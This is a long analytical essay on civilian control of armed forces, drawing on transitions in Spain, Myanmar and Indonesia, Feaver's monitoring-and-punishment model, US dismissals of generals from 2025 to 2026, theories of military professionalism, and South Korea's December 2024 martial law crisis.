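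A parallel force answers to one leader and usually escapes the legislature's scrutiny, so it does not provide civilian control in the democratic sense. When that leader loses an election, the winner takes over a force whose members owe their positions to a rival.

### What armies keep when they hand over power

Most military governments eventually return power to civilians, but they often negotiate or impose terms first. In Chile, Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. His constitution reserved four Senate seats for former commanders of the armed forces and national police, and stopped the president from dismissing serving commanders. A law gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue. A 1978 amnesty covered most crimes of the regime's first years. Pinochet remained army commander until 1998.

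Each of these terms weakened a different means of control. Reserved seats helped block reform, the copper money kept Congress from disciplining the armed forces by cutting their budget, and the amnesty kept officers out of court. Armies elsewhere have protected their income by running businesses, as in Egypt, or have kept command of the police and domestic intelligence, which lets them watch the politicians who are supposed to supervise them.

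Such guarantees can still be worth granting. Soldiers who distrust a new democracy's promises, as they do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, are more likely to believe a promise that civilians cannot easily revoke. But civilians may never be able to revoke it. Chile's elected governments abolished the reserved seats and regained the power to dismiss commanders in 2005, and they repealed the copper law in 2019, almost thirty years after Pinochet left the presidency.

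### Spain: taking over in stages

When Francisco Franco died in November 1975, Spain had an army that had won a civil war for him, and officers ran its three service ministries. King Juan Carlos, whom Franco had chosen as his successor, appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister in 1976. Suárez put a reforming general, Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, in charge of defence, and in 1977 replaced the three ministries with one. A civilian took over that ministry in 1979.

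Many officers hated these changes. Suárez had legalised the Communist Party, and the Basque separatist group ETA was killing soldiers. In 1978 the authorities uncovered a plot to seize the cabinet, but a court sentenced one of its leaders, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, to only seven months in prison.

On 23 February 1981 Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the lower house of parliament and held its members at gunpoint. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, and the plotters told other commanders that King Juan Carlos supported them. The king telephoned the commanders to deny it, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and ordered them to uphold the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered the next day. Most commanders had waited to see which side would win, as Singh's theory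 predicts.

The coup's failure discredited the officers who most opposed reform, but it did not by itself give the ministry control of the army. A military court sentenced General Alfonso Armada, one of the chief plotters, to six years. The government appealed, and in 1983 the civilian Supreme Court raised his sentence to thirty years. By then the Socialists had won a large parliamentary majority, and their defence minister, Narcís Serra, held the post for more than eight years. A 1984 law turned the joint chiefs from a command body into advisers and placed a new chief of defence staff under the minister. Serra then cut the size of the army, changed how officers earned promotion and confined military courts mainly to military offences.

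In *The Military Transition* (2010), Serra argued that a government has to get the army out of politics before it can take over military policy, and that the second task takes longer. Kuehn and Croissant's data support the second claim. However, Serra was describing his own success, and Spain was lucky that the king did not hesitate to oppose the 1981 coup attempt. If he had, the same gradual approach might now seem to have been disastrously slow.

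### Myanmar: control with a lock on it

By the time Myanmar's army wrote the 2008 constitution, it had ruled in one form or another since 1962. The constitution let the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of parliament and choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. It also let the army manage its own affairs, gave members of the former junta immunity and allowed the commander-in-chief to take over the state in an emergency.

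Myanmar's parliament had 664 seats, of which the army filled 166. A party loyal to the army could reach a majority of 333 by winning 167 of the 498 elected seats, or about a third, while its opponents needed about two-thirds. Important constitutional amendments required more than 75 per cent of the votes, or at least 499, followed by a referendum. Even if every elected member had voted for a change, at least one officer would have had to join them.

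In Myanmar, Aung San Suu Kyi's opposition party, the National League for Democracy, took power after a landslide in 2015. In March 2020 it proposed to reduce the army's seats in parliament in stages, but the military members blocked the plan. That November the party won 396 of the 476 seats contested, while the army's party won 33. The army alleged fraud, which the election commission denied.

On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. A vice-president whom the military members had nominated became acting president, declared an emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The army thus presented its coup as lawful under its own constitution. A civil war followed. The junta dissolved Suu Kyi's party in 2023 and held elections without it from December 2025.

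Myanmar's 2021 coup is puzzling because the army already had nearly all the protection that guarantees can provide. Min Aung Hlaing, its commander-in-chief, was due to retire within months, and the 2020 election had ended any realistic hope that he could become president legally. Many observers think this mattered more than any threat to the army as an institution, though only the generals know their motives. The powers reserved for the army gave them the means to act. They already controlled the police through the home affairs ministry, and military companies gave them an income that parliament could not cut.

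### Indonesia: a partial withdrawal

Under President Suharto, Indonesia's army followed a doctrine called *dwifungsi*, or dual function, which gave it a political role alongside defence. Officers sat in parliament and ran provinces and state companies. An economic crisis and mass protests forced Suharto to resign in May 1998. The army was divided and unpopular, and its leaders chose to give up some of its political power before civilians took it.

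Over the next six years the army cut its ties with Suharto's party, separated from the police and lost its seats in parliament. A 2004 law barred serving officers from politics and business and allowed them to work in only ten civilian agencies. It also gave the government five years to take over the army's companies.

When Indonesia's army withdrew from formal politics, it kept its territorial command, a network of posts that runs alongside the civil administration down to the villages. The government took over only part of the army's businesses, and soldiers accused of ordinary crimes still went before military courts. Marcus Mietzner, who has studied these reforms, blames much of this on quarrels among civilians. In 2001, for example, President Abdurrahman Wahid wanted the army's help to dissolve the legislature. The generals refused, and the politicians who removed him owed the army a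 political favor.

In March 2025 parliament amended the 2004 law. Serving officers may now work in 14 civilian agencies, including the attorney general's office and the counterterrorism agency. The amendment also raised retirement ages and gave the armed forces a role in responding to cyber threats. President Prabowo Subianto, a former special forces general and once Suharto's son-in-law, supported it. His government said officers would still have to leave the service before taking any other civilian job. Students and rights groups protested that *dwifungsi* was coming back. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected petitions challenging how parliament had passed the amendment.

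The law reverses the direction of reform, although comparisons with Suharto's time go too far because it does not restore the army's seats in parliament or its hold on government. Elected politicians made this change themselves, which shows that an army can regain a political role without defying civilians if they invite it back.

### Testing the explanations

Scholars have offered several general explanations for why some states fail to control their armies. The three cases are evidence against the simpler versions of these explanations, but they cannot prove any of them.

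| Possible cause | Spain | Myanmar | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak civilian parties | Until the 1982 election | No, one party dominated | Yes, many rival parties |
| Internal war | ETA's terrorism | Since 1948 | In several regions, much reduced after 2005 |
| Army businesses | Minor | Large | Large, partly taken over |
| Colonial inheritance | Former colonial power | Army formed to end British rule | Army formed to end Dutch rule |
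| Foreign support | Prospect of joining Western Europe's institutions | Arms from China and Russia | Western backing under Suharto |

Colonial history explains some of the difference between states. The armies of Myanmar and Indonesia grew out of independence struggles, and their officers claimed a right to guide the states they had helped to found. But India and Pakistan divided a single colonial army between them in 1947, and only Pakistan's later seized power. In *Army and Nation* (2015), Steven Wilkinson argues that Pakistan inherited a less ethnically balanced force and had a weaker ruling party, while Indian leaders reorganised the army's command to make a coup harder.

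An army's economic interests better explain why officers resist reform than why they launch coups. Before the 2021 coup, Myanmar's military companies were making money under the elected government, and nobody was about to take them away.

Foreign support strengthens whichever side receives it. Nigeria helped save an elected president in Benin, while Russian forces helped save a junta in Niger. Spain joined NATO in 1982 and the European Community in 1986, which gave its officers a new mission and its politicians a reason to finish the reforms. But NATO membership alone offers little protection against coups, since Greece and Turkey were already members when their armies seized power in 1967 and 1980.

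There is more evidence that internal war makes civilian control hard to establish. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop. Tchiani justified his coup by the elected government's failure to defeat jihadist insurgents. Violence then worsened under his rule, and the rebels of August 2026 included front-line soldiers from one of the regions with the heaviest losses. Who does the fighting may also matter. Spain's governments relied mainly on the police and the Civil Guard against ETA, which gave the army less reason to claim authority at home.

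A strong civilian party helped in Spain, where the Socialists' majority let one minister pursue reform for eight years, while divided parties slowed reform in Indonesia. Myanmar had the most dominant civilian party of the three but the worst outcome. Its majority could not lawfully appoint the defence minister or change the constitution, whereas the Socialists could appoint the defence minister and had little need to change Spain's constitution. Popular support seems to bring an army under control only where the law gives elected leaders authority over it and enough officers obey that law.

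## Monitoring, punishment and dismissal

Where officers accept that elected leaders have the final word, a coup is no longer the main worry, but ministers still have to find out whether officers are carrying out government policy and decide what to do when they are not. Feaver's theory of monitoring and punishment, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), deals with this everyday problem.

### The model

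In Feaver's model, civilians first choose how closely to watch the military. The military then decides whether to "work", which means doing what civilians want as well as it can, or to "shirk". Even officers who labour day and night for a plan that their minister has rejected are shirking. According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver also counts officers as shirking if they carry out every order but behave in ways that weaken civilian authority in the long run.

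Whether officers obey or shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely civilians are to catch them shirking, and what they expect to happen if caught. Feaver assumes that officers dislike policies that needlessly risk their lives, and want freedom from interference and overwhelming force when they fight. They also value honour, which may lead them to obey even when they could get away with shirking.

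Most earlier work on principals and agents assumed that a principal who catches an agent misbehaving will punish him. Feaver drops that assumption, because a president may not dare to punish a popular general.

Suppose the military gains 3 from shirking and loses 10 if punished. Officers compare the gain with the expected loss, which is 10 times the chance of detection times the chance of punishment once detected.

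| Chance of detection | Share of detected cases punished | Expected cost | What the military does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 2 | Shirks |
| 50% | 100% | 5 | Complies |
| 50% | 40% | 2 | Shirks |

With these numbers, officers comply only if the chance that civilians will both catch and punish them is above 30 per cent. A president who punishes 40 per cent of the shirking he detects would have to detect more than 75 per cent of all shirking. Close monitoring takes time and staff and annoys officers, so the civilians in the last row are worse off than those in the first, even though they get the same result. They could instead appoint a general whose views are closer to their own. A general who would gain only 1 from shirking would comply in all three cases.

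Real officers may not calculate like this. *Paved with Good Intentions* (Maurer, 2021) argues that public officials are not necessarily rational actors, and that an officer's mindset helps explain why he broke a norm. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds on Feaver's theory but adds the influence of each service's culture. Feaver can answer that his model already counts honour among officers' preferences. Including honour makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher can attribute any unexpected obedience to a strong sense of honour.

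### Ways to watch and punish

The law requires officers to report regularly to civilians. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 5*, for example, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses the risks to American military strategy every year, and the defence secretary sends the assessment to Congress with any comments.

Civilian staff in a defence ministry can check such reports and compare the military's plans and cost estimates with their own. Other officers can help too. American law lets any member of the Joint Chiefs submit a dissenting opinion, which the chairman must present together with his own advice.

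Feaver uses the term "fire alarms" for outsiders with a reason to expose shirking, such as journalists, think tanks and competing services. They require little of the government, but a navy that readily exposes the air force's inflated estimates may keep quiet about shirking that both services engage in. His "police patrols" are audits and investigations that civilians start themselves. These can uncover shirking that no outsider wants to report, but officers find them more intrusive.

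Civilians use promotion to pick officers who are likely to cooperate. Feaver thinks it is at least plausible that the temperament that wins battles also makes an officer hard to control. In the United States, three- and four-star rank comes with a particular post, and the Senate must confirm the president's nominee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026). An officer who loses such a post usually has to find another, accept a lower rank or retire.

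Removing officers from their posts is much easier than expelling them from the service. Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers* notes that nobody doubts the president's power to relieve officers of command and replace them. But the U.S. Code's *Commissioned officers* generally allows dismissal from the armed forces only after a general court-martial or, in time of war, by order of the president. A court-martial can also send an officer to prison, but prosecutors have to prove an offence. A president can rebuke a general in private or stop inviting him to meetings without having to prove anything.

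These punishments work only if officers are willing to accept them, which is one reason Feaver confines his conclusions to established democracies. Elsewhere, attempts to discipline generals have sometimes set off coups.

### MacArthur and Powell

Truman could easily detect MacArthur's defiance because it was public. In December 1950 Truman ordered officials, including commanders abroad, to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington. The following March, MacArthur learned that Truman was about to propose talks to end the fighting in Korea. He issued a statement that belittled China's army and threatened to widen the war, which ruined the proposal. On 5 April 1951 the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using Nationalist Chinese troops from Taiwan and declared that there was no substitute for victory. Truman relieved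 MacArthur of command six days later.

Truman was unpopular and MacArthur was a hero of the Second World War, so other officers might well have expected MacArthur to get away with defying him. Feaver argues that the dismissal shaped officers' expectations of punishment for the rest of the Cold War. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises his argument that the military did what civilians wanted during those years, despite wide disagreement between them, because monitoring was relatively easy and officers thought punishment fairly likely.

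In the 1990s civilians still monitored closely, yet officers stalled and leaked to the press far more. Feaver argues that the preferences of civilian and military leaders had moved further apart while the expected punishment had fallen. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a post held from 1989 by General Colin Powell, whom the Gulf War made very popular. Bill Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam, seemed unlikely to punish anyone. This case matches the last row of the illustrative table, probably with a gain from shirking of more than 3.

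Owens also writes in the same essay that there was practically no civilian oversight of the military under Clinton, which weakens this account. If he is right, officers may have shirked because they did not expect to be caught, and the decade would not be an example of shirking under close monitoring.

Clinton had promised in his 1992 campaign to let gay men and lesbians serve openly. Powell opposed the change in public, and the other chiefs and powerful members of Congress agreed with him. Clinton postponed the change in January 1993. The eventual compromise, known as "don't ask, don't tell", let gay people serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. Powell stayed in his post until his term ended that September, when Clinton gave him a medal.

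Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare Truman's dismissal of MacArthur with Clinton's failure to punish Powell for opposing an end to the ban on gay service members. They conclude that civilian leaders punish shirking when the issue matters enough to them and the military supports the punishment. Truman feared that MacArthur would drag the country into a much larger war, and the Joint Chiefs agreed to the dismissal before he ordered it. Clinton cared more about the economy than about the ban, and the chiefs sided with Powell.

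The explanation is plausible, but Bessner and Lorber derived it from these same two cases. Both conditions held in 1951 and neither did in 1993, so comparing the cases cannot show which condition mattered. It is also unclear whose support counts as the military's. Swain (2014), in *About Face*, writes that the main army commanders in the field almost unanimously resented Truman's aims in Korea, though the chiefs in Washington supported him. If presidents need generals' approval to punish a general, civilian control depends partly on the consent of the officers it is supposed to restrain.

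Bessner and Lorber have little doubt that Powell was insubordinate, but others could reasonably disagree. American law lets members of the Joint Chiefs make recommendations to Congress once they have informed the defence secretary, and Congress had its own authority over the ban. But Powell went beyond such recommendations when he argued publicly against a promise the president had just won an election on.

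### How closely to question commanders

In *Supreme Command* (2002), the political scientist Eliot Cohen argues that civilians should question their commanders persistently, even about operations. He found that Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion all demanded explanations from their generals, checked the answers with other officers, and overruled or replaced commanders who could not satisfy them. Cohen calls this an unequal dialogue, because both sides speak frankly but the civilian decides.

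His main reason is that military choices have political results. Bombing a rail yard near a border is partly a tactical decision, but it may also determine whether a neighbouring country enters the war. Generals also disagree with one another, so a leader who wants to defer to military advice still has to choose whose advice to follow.

Huntington's followers would leave operations to the officers, and they usually point to Vietnam. Swain recounts that President Lyndon Johnson imposed restrictive rules of engagement and sometimes chose bombing targets himself, and Owens calls it an article of faith among officers that civilian meddling lost the war. A president is too far away to judge the weather or the air defences over a target. Officers who expect civilians to rewrite their plans also have less reason to feel responsible for them. In Feaver's theory, civilians can also use autonomy as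 a reward, by monitoring officers who cooperate less closely. They give up that incentive if they always watch closely.

Cohen replies that Johnson picked targets but never seriously questioned his generals' strategy of wearing the enemy down. That is a good answer on Vietnam, but Iraq is harder for him to explain. Before the 2003 invasion, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld questioned his commanders relentlessly and pressed them to use fewer troops. When the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers, Rumsfeld's deputy publicly dismissed the estimate. The invading force defeated Iraq's army but was too small to keep order afterwards. Owens defended Rumsfeld's right to press the military, but warned that summer that officers believed Rumsfeld wanted to surround himself with "yes-men".

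The leaders Cohen studied all won their wars, which may make their habits look more effective than they were. Adolf Hitler also overruled his generals constantly, and he lost. Persistent questioning seems to help when officers can give an unwelcome answer without losing their jobs and the leader is willing to change his mind.

### The dismissals since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about 16 months into a four-year term. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the navy, and General James Slife, the air force's vice chief of staff, at the same time. *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026) lists many later departures, including that of General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, who retired at Hegseth's demand in April 2026, a few weeks into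 a war with Iran.

The number of dismissals is uncertain. El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* counts roughly two dozen senior officers by late October 2026. In September 2026, Hegseth said he had fired about 10 per cent of generals and admirals, which would be more than 80. He combined this with a 10 per cent cut in posts to claim a total reduction of 20 per cent. Yet Ya Libnan's *Pentagon’s Hegseth says 20 % of US generals who did not fit* (2026) gives official figures of 831 generals and admirals in May 2025 and 851 in July 2026. Dismissals do not reduce the total if the officers are replaced.

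The president has wide legal power to remove senior officers. By law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff "serves at the pleasure of the President". Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military*, by a former navy personnel lawyer, accepts that presidents have broad discretion but finds the nature and scope of the removals troubling. RadarOnline's *'It Disturbs Me'* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has called the removals illegal. *Congress's Power over Military Offices* rejects the executive branch's claim to complete authority over officers and argues that Congress may shape the posts and disciplinary rules through which a president commands.

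By law, a president who removes a member of the Joint Chiefs must send Congress the reason within five days. George formally retired, so it is debatable whether this requirement applied in his case. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Hegseth refused to explain George's removal, and in June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted unanimously for a wider rule covering other senior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a similar proposal in the Senate committee's bill, which would also require a detailed report within 30 days.

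In public, Hegseth has given mostly general reasons. In February 2025 he said that new leaders would focus the military on deterring, fighting and winning wars, according to Roll Call's *Trump fires chairman of joint chiefs as part of Pentagon shakeup* (2025). In September 2026 he said that generals who seemed to treat civilian control as only a recommendation no longer had their jobs, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing CBS News. El Cronista lists more specific reasons, which officials have given to reporters but the Pentagon has not confirmed. They include past work on diversity programmes, disagreements with Hegseth (one of them over using troops on American streets), and closeness to Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Trump often attacks.

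Supporters of the dismissals can appeal to Feaver's model, in which close monitoring achieves little if officers never expect punishment. A president who believes generals are obstructing him therefore has reason to replace some of them publicly. Supporters can also argue that voters chose Trump and that a president's right to be wrong covers his choice of commanders. Some Republicans accept part of this case. Senator Joni Ernst would not say a 20 per cent reduction was unwarranted, but she complained that Hegseth had acted without explaining it to Congress.

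Critics see a demand for personal and ideological loyalty. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin argue in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that Hegseth is remaking the force to match his beliefs, which harms morale and encourages service members to side with one part of society against the rest. Republican Senator Susan Collins said the cuts seemed "targeted on ideology" and objected that a disproportionate number of black and female officers were missing out on promotion.

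Critics also complain that the remaining officers will stop speaking frankly. Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore, whom Hegseth fired in August 2025, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 as an opponent of Hegseth. In the Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired*, she says that some of the leaders still in place may tell him only what he wants to hear. The Pentagon denies that her dismissal was political but still gives no reason for it.

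Dismissing officers without giving reasons also matters in Feaver's model, because punishment deters shirking only if officers who shirk are more likely to be punished than those who comply. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that half of the officers who shirk lose their posts, but so do 30 per cent of those who comply, perhaps because of a past assignment or a friendship. Complying then reduces an officer's expected loss by only 2, from 5 to 3, which is less than the 3 gained by shirking. Officers who cannot tell what will end their careers also have a reason to keep unwelcome advice to themselves.

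The replacements are weak evidence either way. Trump chose Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general, to succeed Brown, and had to waive the legal requirement that a chairman have held one of a few top posts. Defence24's *Trump appoints new US Army Chief of Staff* reports that in November 2026 he nominated General Christopher LaNeve to succeed George. LaNeve had been Hegseth's senior military assistant, but had also commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea.

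When Truman dismissed MacArthur, he could point to a written order and to public statements that broke it. The administration has named no such act by Brown, Franchetti or George. They may have resisted in private, but there is little public evidence that they disobeyed anyone. The reasons that officials, most of them anonymous, have described to reporters fit a loyalty test better than punishment for disobedience.

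The case of Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's chief planner, is different. When Hegseth fired him in October 2026, the Pentagon accused him of leaking classified information about the wars in Iran and Ukraine. If he did, that was shirking in Feaver's sense and possibly a crime. But *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) reports that an anonymous source gave ABC News a vaguer reason, a lack of confidence in him. In November, The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* relayed a Washington Post report that the military was preparing criminal charges. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Sylvia may have spoken only in general terms to avoid revealing secrets, as senior officers routinely do. Hegseth did not have to prove the leak before firing him, but prosecutors would have to prove it at a court martial.

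## Professional duty and the refusal of unlawful orders

Officers in established democracies mostly obey without any general being fired. Samuel Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz attributed this to professional duty. In *Military professionalism and civil control*, Larson (1974) contrasts their approach with the external political and administrative checks that the United States strengthened after the Second World War. Duty can also require a soldier to disobey an order to commit a crime.

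### Two ideas of the professional officer

Huntington compared officers to doctors and lawyers. *It's Time to Crowd-Source Questions About Civil-Military Relationships* (Maurer, 2019) lists the three marks of a profession that Huntington found in officers: expertise in managing violence, responsibility to the society they serve, and a sense of belonging to a distinct body.

Huntington used the term "objective control" for a bargain in which officers get professional independence in return for staying out of politics. Civilians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and officers plan and run the operations. He expected this independence to make officers more professional and therefore uninterested in ruling.

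Huntington used the term "subjective control" for civilians intervening directly in military affairs or filling the officer corps with people who share their politics. A president who promotes only party members controls the army this way. Huntington objected that this gives power to one group of civilians at the expense of others. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, he also thought it would lead to lost battles, because officers would have to defer to civilians on military questions.

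Huntington's ideas were controversial in 1957. Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), places him in an older American debate. General Emory Upton had admired Prussia and wanted a standing professional army, while General John McAuley Palmer wanted citizen-soldiers with close ties to society. Huntington sided with Upton, and some early readers accused him of glorifying militarism. Military academies now teach his theory as the foundation of the military profession.

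Brooks thinks Huntington's teaching has harmed officers' judgement, because he told them to keep politics out of their analysis as well as their conduct. During Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces there, pressed for more troops. He said ten years later that perhaps he should have accepted fewer, but that as a "technician" he had needed the extra troops to meet his objectives. An officer who thinks like this can give advice that is militarily correct but useless to a president who has to consider whether the public will support the war.

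In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Janowitz argued that nuclear weapons and limited wars had made it impossible to separate military from political questions. He wanted a "constabulary force" that would use as little violence as possible and aim at stable international relations rather than victory. Its officers would study politics and keep close ties to civilian life, so that they shared the values of the society they defended.

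Huntington's followers can reply that officers who understand politics may also be better at political maneuvering. An army that reflects a bitterly divided society may bring those divisions into its ranks. Coletta and Crosbie (2021), in *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together*, reject the choice between the two theories. The two are at least partly compatible, since an officer can stay out of party politics, as Huntington wanted, while learning enough about politics to foresee the effects of a bombing campaign.

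### Does professionalism explain obedience?

Feaver objected in 1996 that Huntington's and Janowitz's theories both rely too heavily on professionalism. Huntington claimed that professional officers obey civilians, but he also made obedience part of the definition of a professional. In the Ashbrook Center's summary of his view, "a military that does not obey is not professional." If a well-trained general staff seized power, Huntington could say that its members had stopped being professionals, so no coup could count against his theory. Feaver thought Janowitz's answer was very similar, because officers who share a democracy's values will by definition accept civilian control.

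One reply is to define professionalism without mentioning obedience, for example by years of schooling and promotion on merit. The claim that professional officers obey civilian governments can then be tested, but the evidence counts against it. Brazil had a well-educated officer corps when its army took power in 1964. Alfred Stepan found that its officers had studied economics and internal security at their war college and had come to believe that they could govern better than the politicians. Samuel Finer had warned in 1962 that professional officers might see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in office.

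Huntington's defenders can also treat professionalism as an ethic that armies teach. Cadets who learn that a coup would disgrace them may later refuse to join one, which could partly explain why officers in strong democracies do not seem to weigh coups as the formal models assume. Feaver's later emphasis on norms gives this reply some support. But an ethic of pure obedience gives no protection when a government orders a crime, so what cadets learn about obedience matters too.

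### Germany's citizens in uniform

In October 1941 a German battalion commander in occupied Belarus ordered his three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas. *Ordinary Soldiers* (2016), a case study for American military personnel, uses their responses to teach the law on orders. One commander complied. Another refused and suffered no serious punishment. The third, Captain Friedrich Nöll, hesitated and asked for the order in writing, then passed it to his first sergeant, who carried it out. A West German court convicted Nöll and the sergeant in the 1950s.

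West Germany founded its new army, the Bundeswehr, in November 1955. Its planners wanted soldiers who would fight for a democracy but would not obey as the soldiers of the Nazi period had. Their doctrine is called *Innere Führung*, literally "inner leadership", and its ideal soldier is a "citizen in uniform". The Bundestag's *The principles of Innere Führung* calls for "obedience born of understanding" instead of blind obedience. Basic training teaches recruits why the armed forces are legitimate, how they belong to society and where the duty to obey ends. It also teaches recruits to lead by setting a goal and letting subordinates choose the means.

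German soldiers have the same rights as other citizens, except where the law restricts those rights to meet the needs of military service. They can vote, join a party, stand for election and belong to an association that represents their interests. They may not campaign on duty or wear their uniforms to political events.

The law sets out when they must obey:

- Superiors may give orders only for official purposes, and only within international law, German law and service regulations.
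- Soldiers may ignore an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, such as an order to paint the captain's house.
- Soldiers must refuse an order that would require them to commit a crime. Those who carry it out are guilty if they knew it was a crime or if this was obvious from what they knew.

Under German law, a soldier who refuses an order because he wrongly believes it is criminal escapes punishment if he could not have avoided the mistake. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court went further and ruled that freedom of conscience protected Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on a software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq.

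German soldiers who refuse a binding order can be imprisoned for up to three years, so Blakemore overstates their freedom when she writes, in a popular history, that many refuse orders without consequence. She also quotes a 2007 government statement that soldiers cannot disobey merely because they disagree with a superior. No German government since 1955 has tried to use the army to overthrow the constitution, so the doctrine has not been tested in the situation its planners feared most.

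### The law of unlawful orders

American military law presumes that orders are lawful. A soldier who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover an order that is plainly illegal, such as one to shoot prisoners.

A soldier who commits a crime on orders has a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. The military appeals court held that even if he had received such an order, anyone of ordinary sense would have recognised it as illegal. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court applies a similar test of manifest illegality to war crimes, and defines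 every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

The table simplifies the position of an American soldier.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience, even if he sincerely thought it unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Usually has a defence | No offence, but he may face a trial before a judge agrees |
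| Obviously criminal | Guilty of the crime | Has done his duty |

Obeying a doubtful order is therefore much safer than refusing it. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. A military judge ruled that it was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge. The rule protects discipline, since armies could not function if every soldier could wait for a legal opinion. But it also means that a government can probably get soldiers to obey an unlawful order by making it look ordinary.

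Soldiers have no right to refuse a lawful order because they disagree with the policy behind it, so a captain who thinks a war is foolish must still deploy. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Howard Levy, an army doctor who had refused to train Special Forces medics and had urged soldiers not to fight in Vietnam. A soldier who openly refuses to commit a crime accepts that a court may judge him. By contrast, an officer who slow rolls a lawful order, the practice the West Point scholar defends, usually hopes that nobody will notice the delay.

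### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol lacked a majority in South Korea's National Assembly, which had blocked much of his programme. He told a handful of ministers about his plan to declare martial law shortly before he announced it on television.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law, claiming that he must defend the country against "anti-state forces" |
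| About 22:50 | Police begin closing the gates of the National Assembly, then let some members and staff through after 23:00 |
| 23:00 | A military decree takes effect that bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 23:37 | Police close the gates again, and members climb the fences |
| About 23:48 | The first special forces helicopters land in the grounds |
| About 00:34 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have blocked doors with furniture |
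| 00:48 | The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the session |
| 01:01 | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to demand an end to martial law, and soldiers soon begin to leave |
| About 04:27 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves minutes later |

Prosecutors said Yoon had also ordered the arrest of the Speaker and the leaders of both main parties (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned him after midnight and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Soldiers never entered the chamber, and nobody was killed.

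Some officers slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over central Seoul, testified that he turned the helicopters away three times because the special forces would not explain their mission. The helicopters arrived about forty minutes late as a result. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received an order to bring lawmakers out, asked his commander to reconsider, and stopped reinforcements at a bridge short of the Assembly. Other soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force against the crowd.

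Three things helped defeat martial law, and their effects are hard to separate because each depended on the others. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes, a clear goal they could reach in one night. But the vote did not end martial law by itself, since Yoon took more than three hours to comply.

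Public resistance gave Assembly members time to vote. Thousands gathered outside, some people stood in front of military vehicles, and staff sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. But the several hundred troops had enough weapons to clear the building if they had been willing to use them. In Gwangju in 1980, soldiers did fire on crowds resisting military rule and killed well over a hundred people.

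When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. The credit given to soldiers and police deserves some caution, because several of the most senior commanders obeyed the president. Many soldiers also did not know what their mission was, so some of their hesitation was confusion rather than principled refusal. Officers who testified to their own reluctance also had an obvious interest in doing so.

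The delay mattered mainly because it gave members time to hold a lawful vote. If the helicopters had landed forty minutes earlier, soldiers would have reached the building well before the session opened. The vote may also have shown other commanders, all at once, that the plan was failing, much as de Gaulle's broadcast did in 1961. In a country whose parliament could not end martial law, the soldiers' hesitation might only have postponed the outcome.

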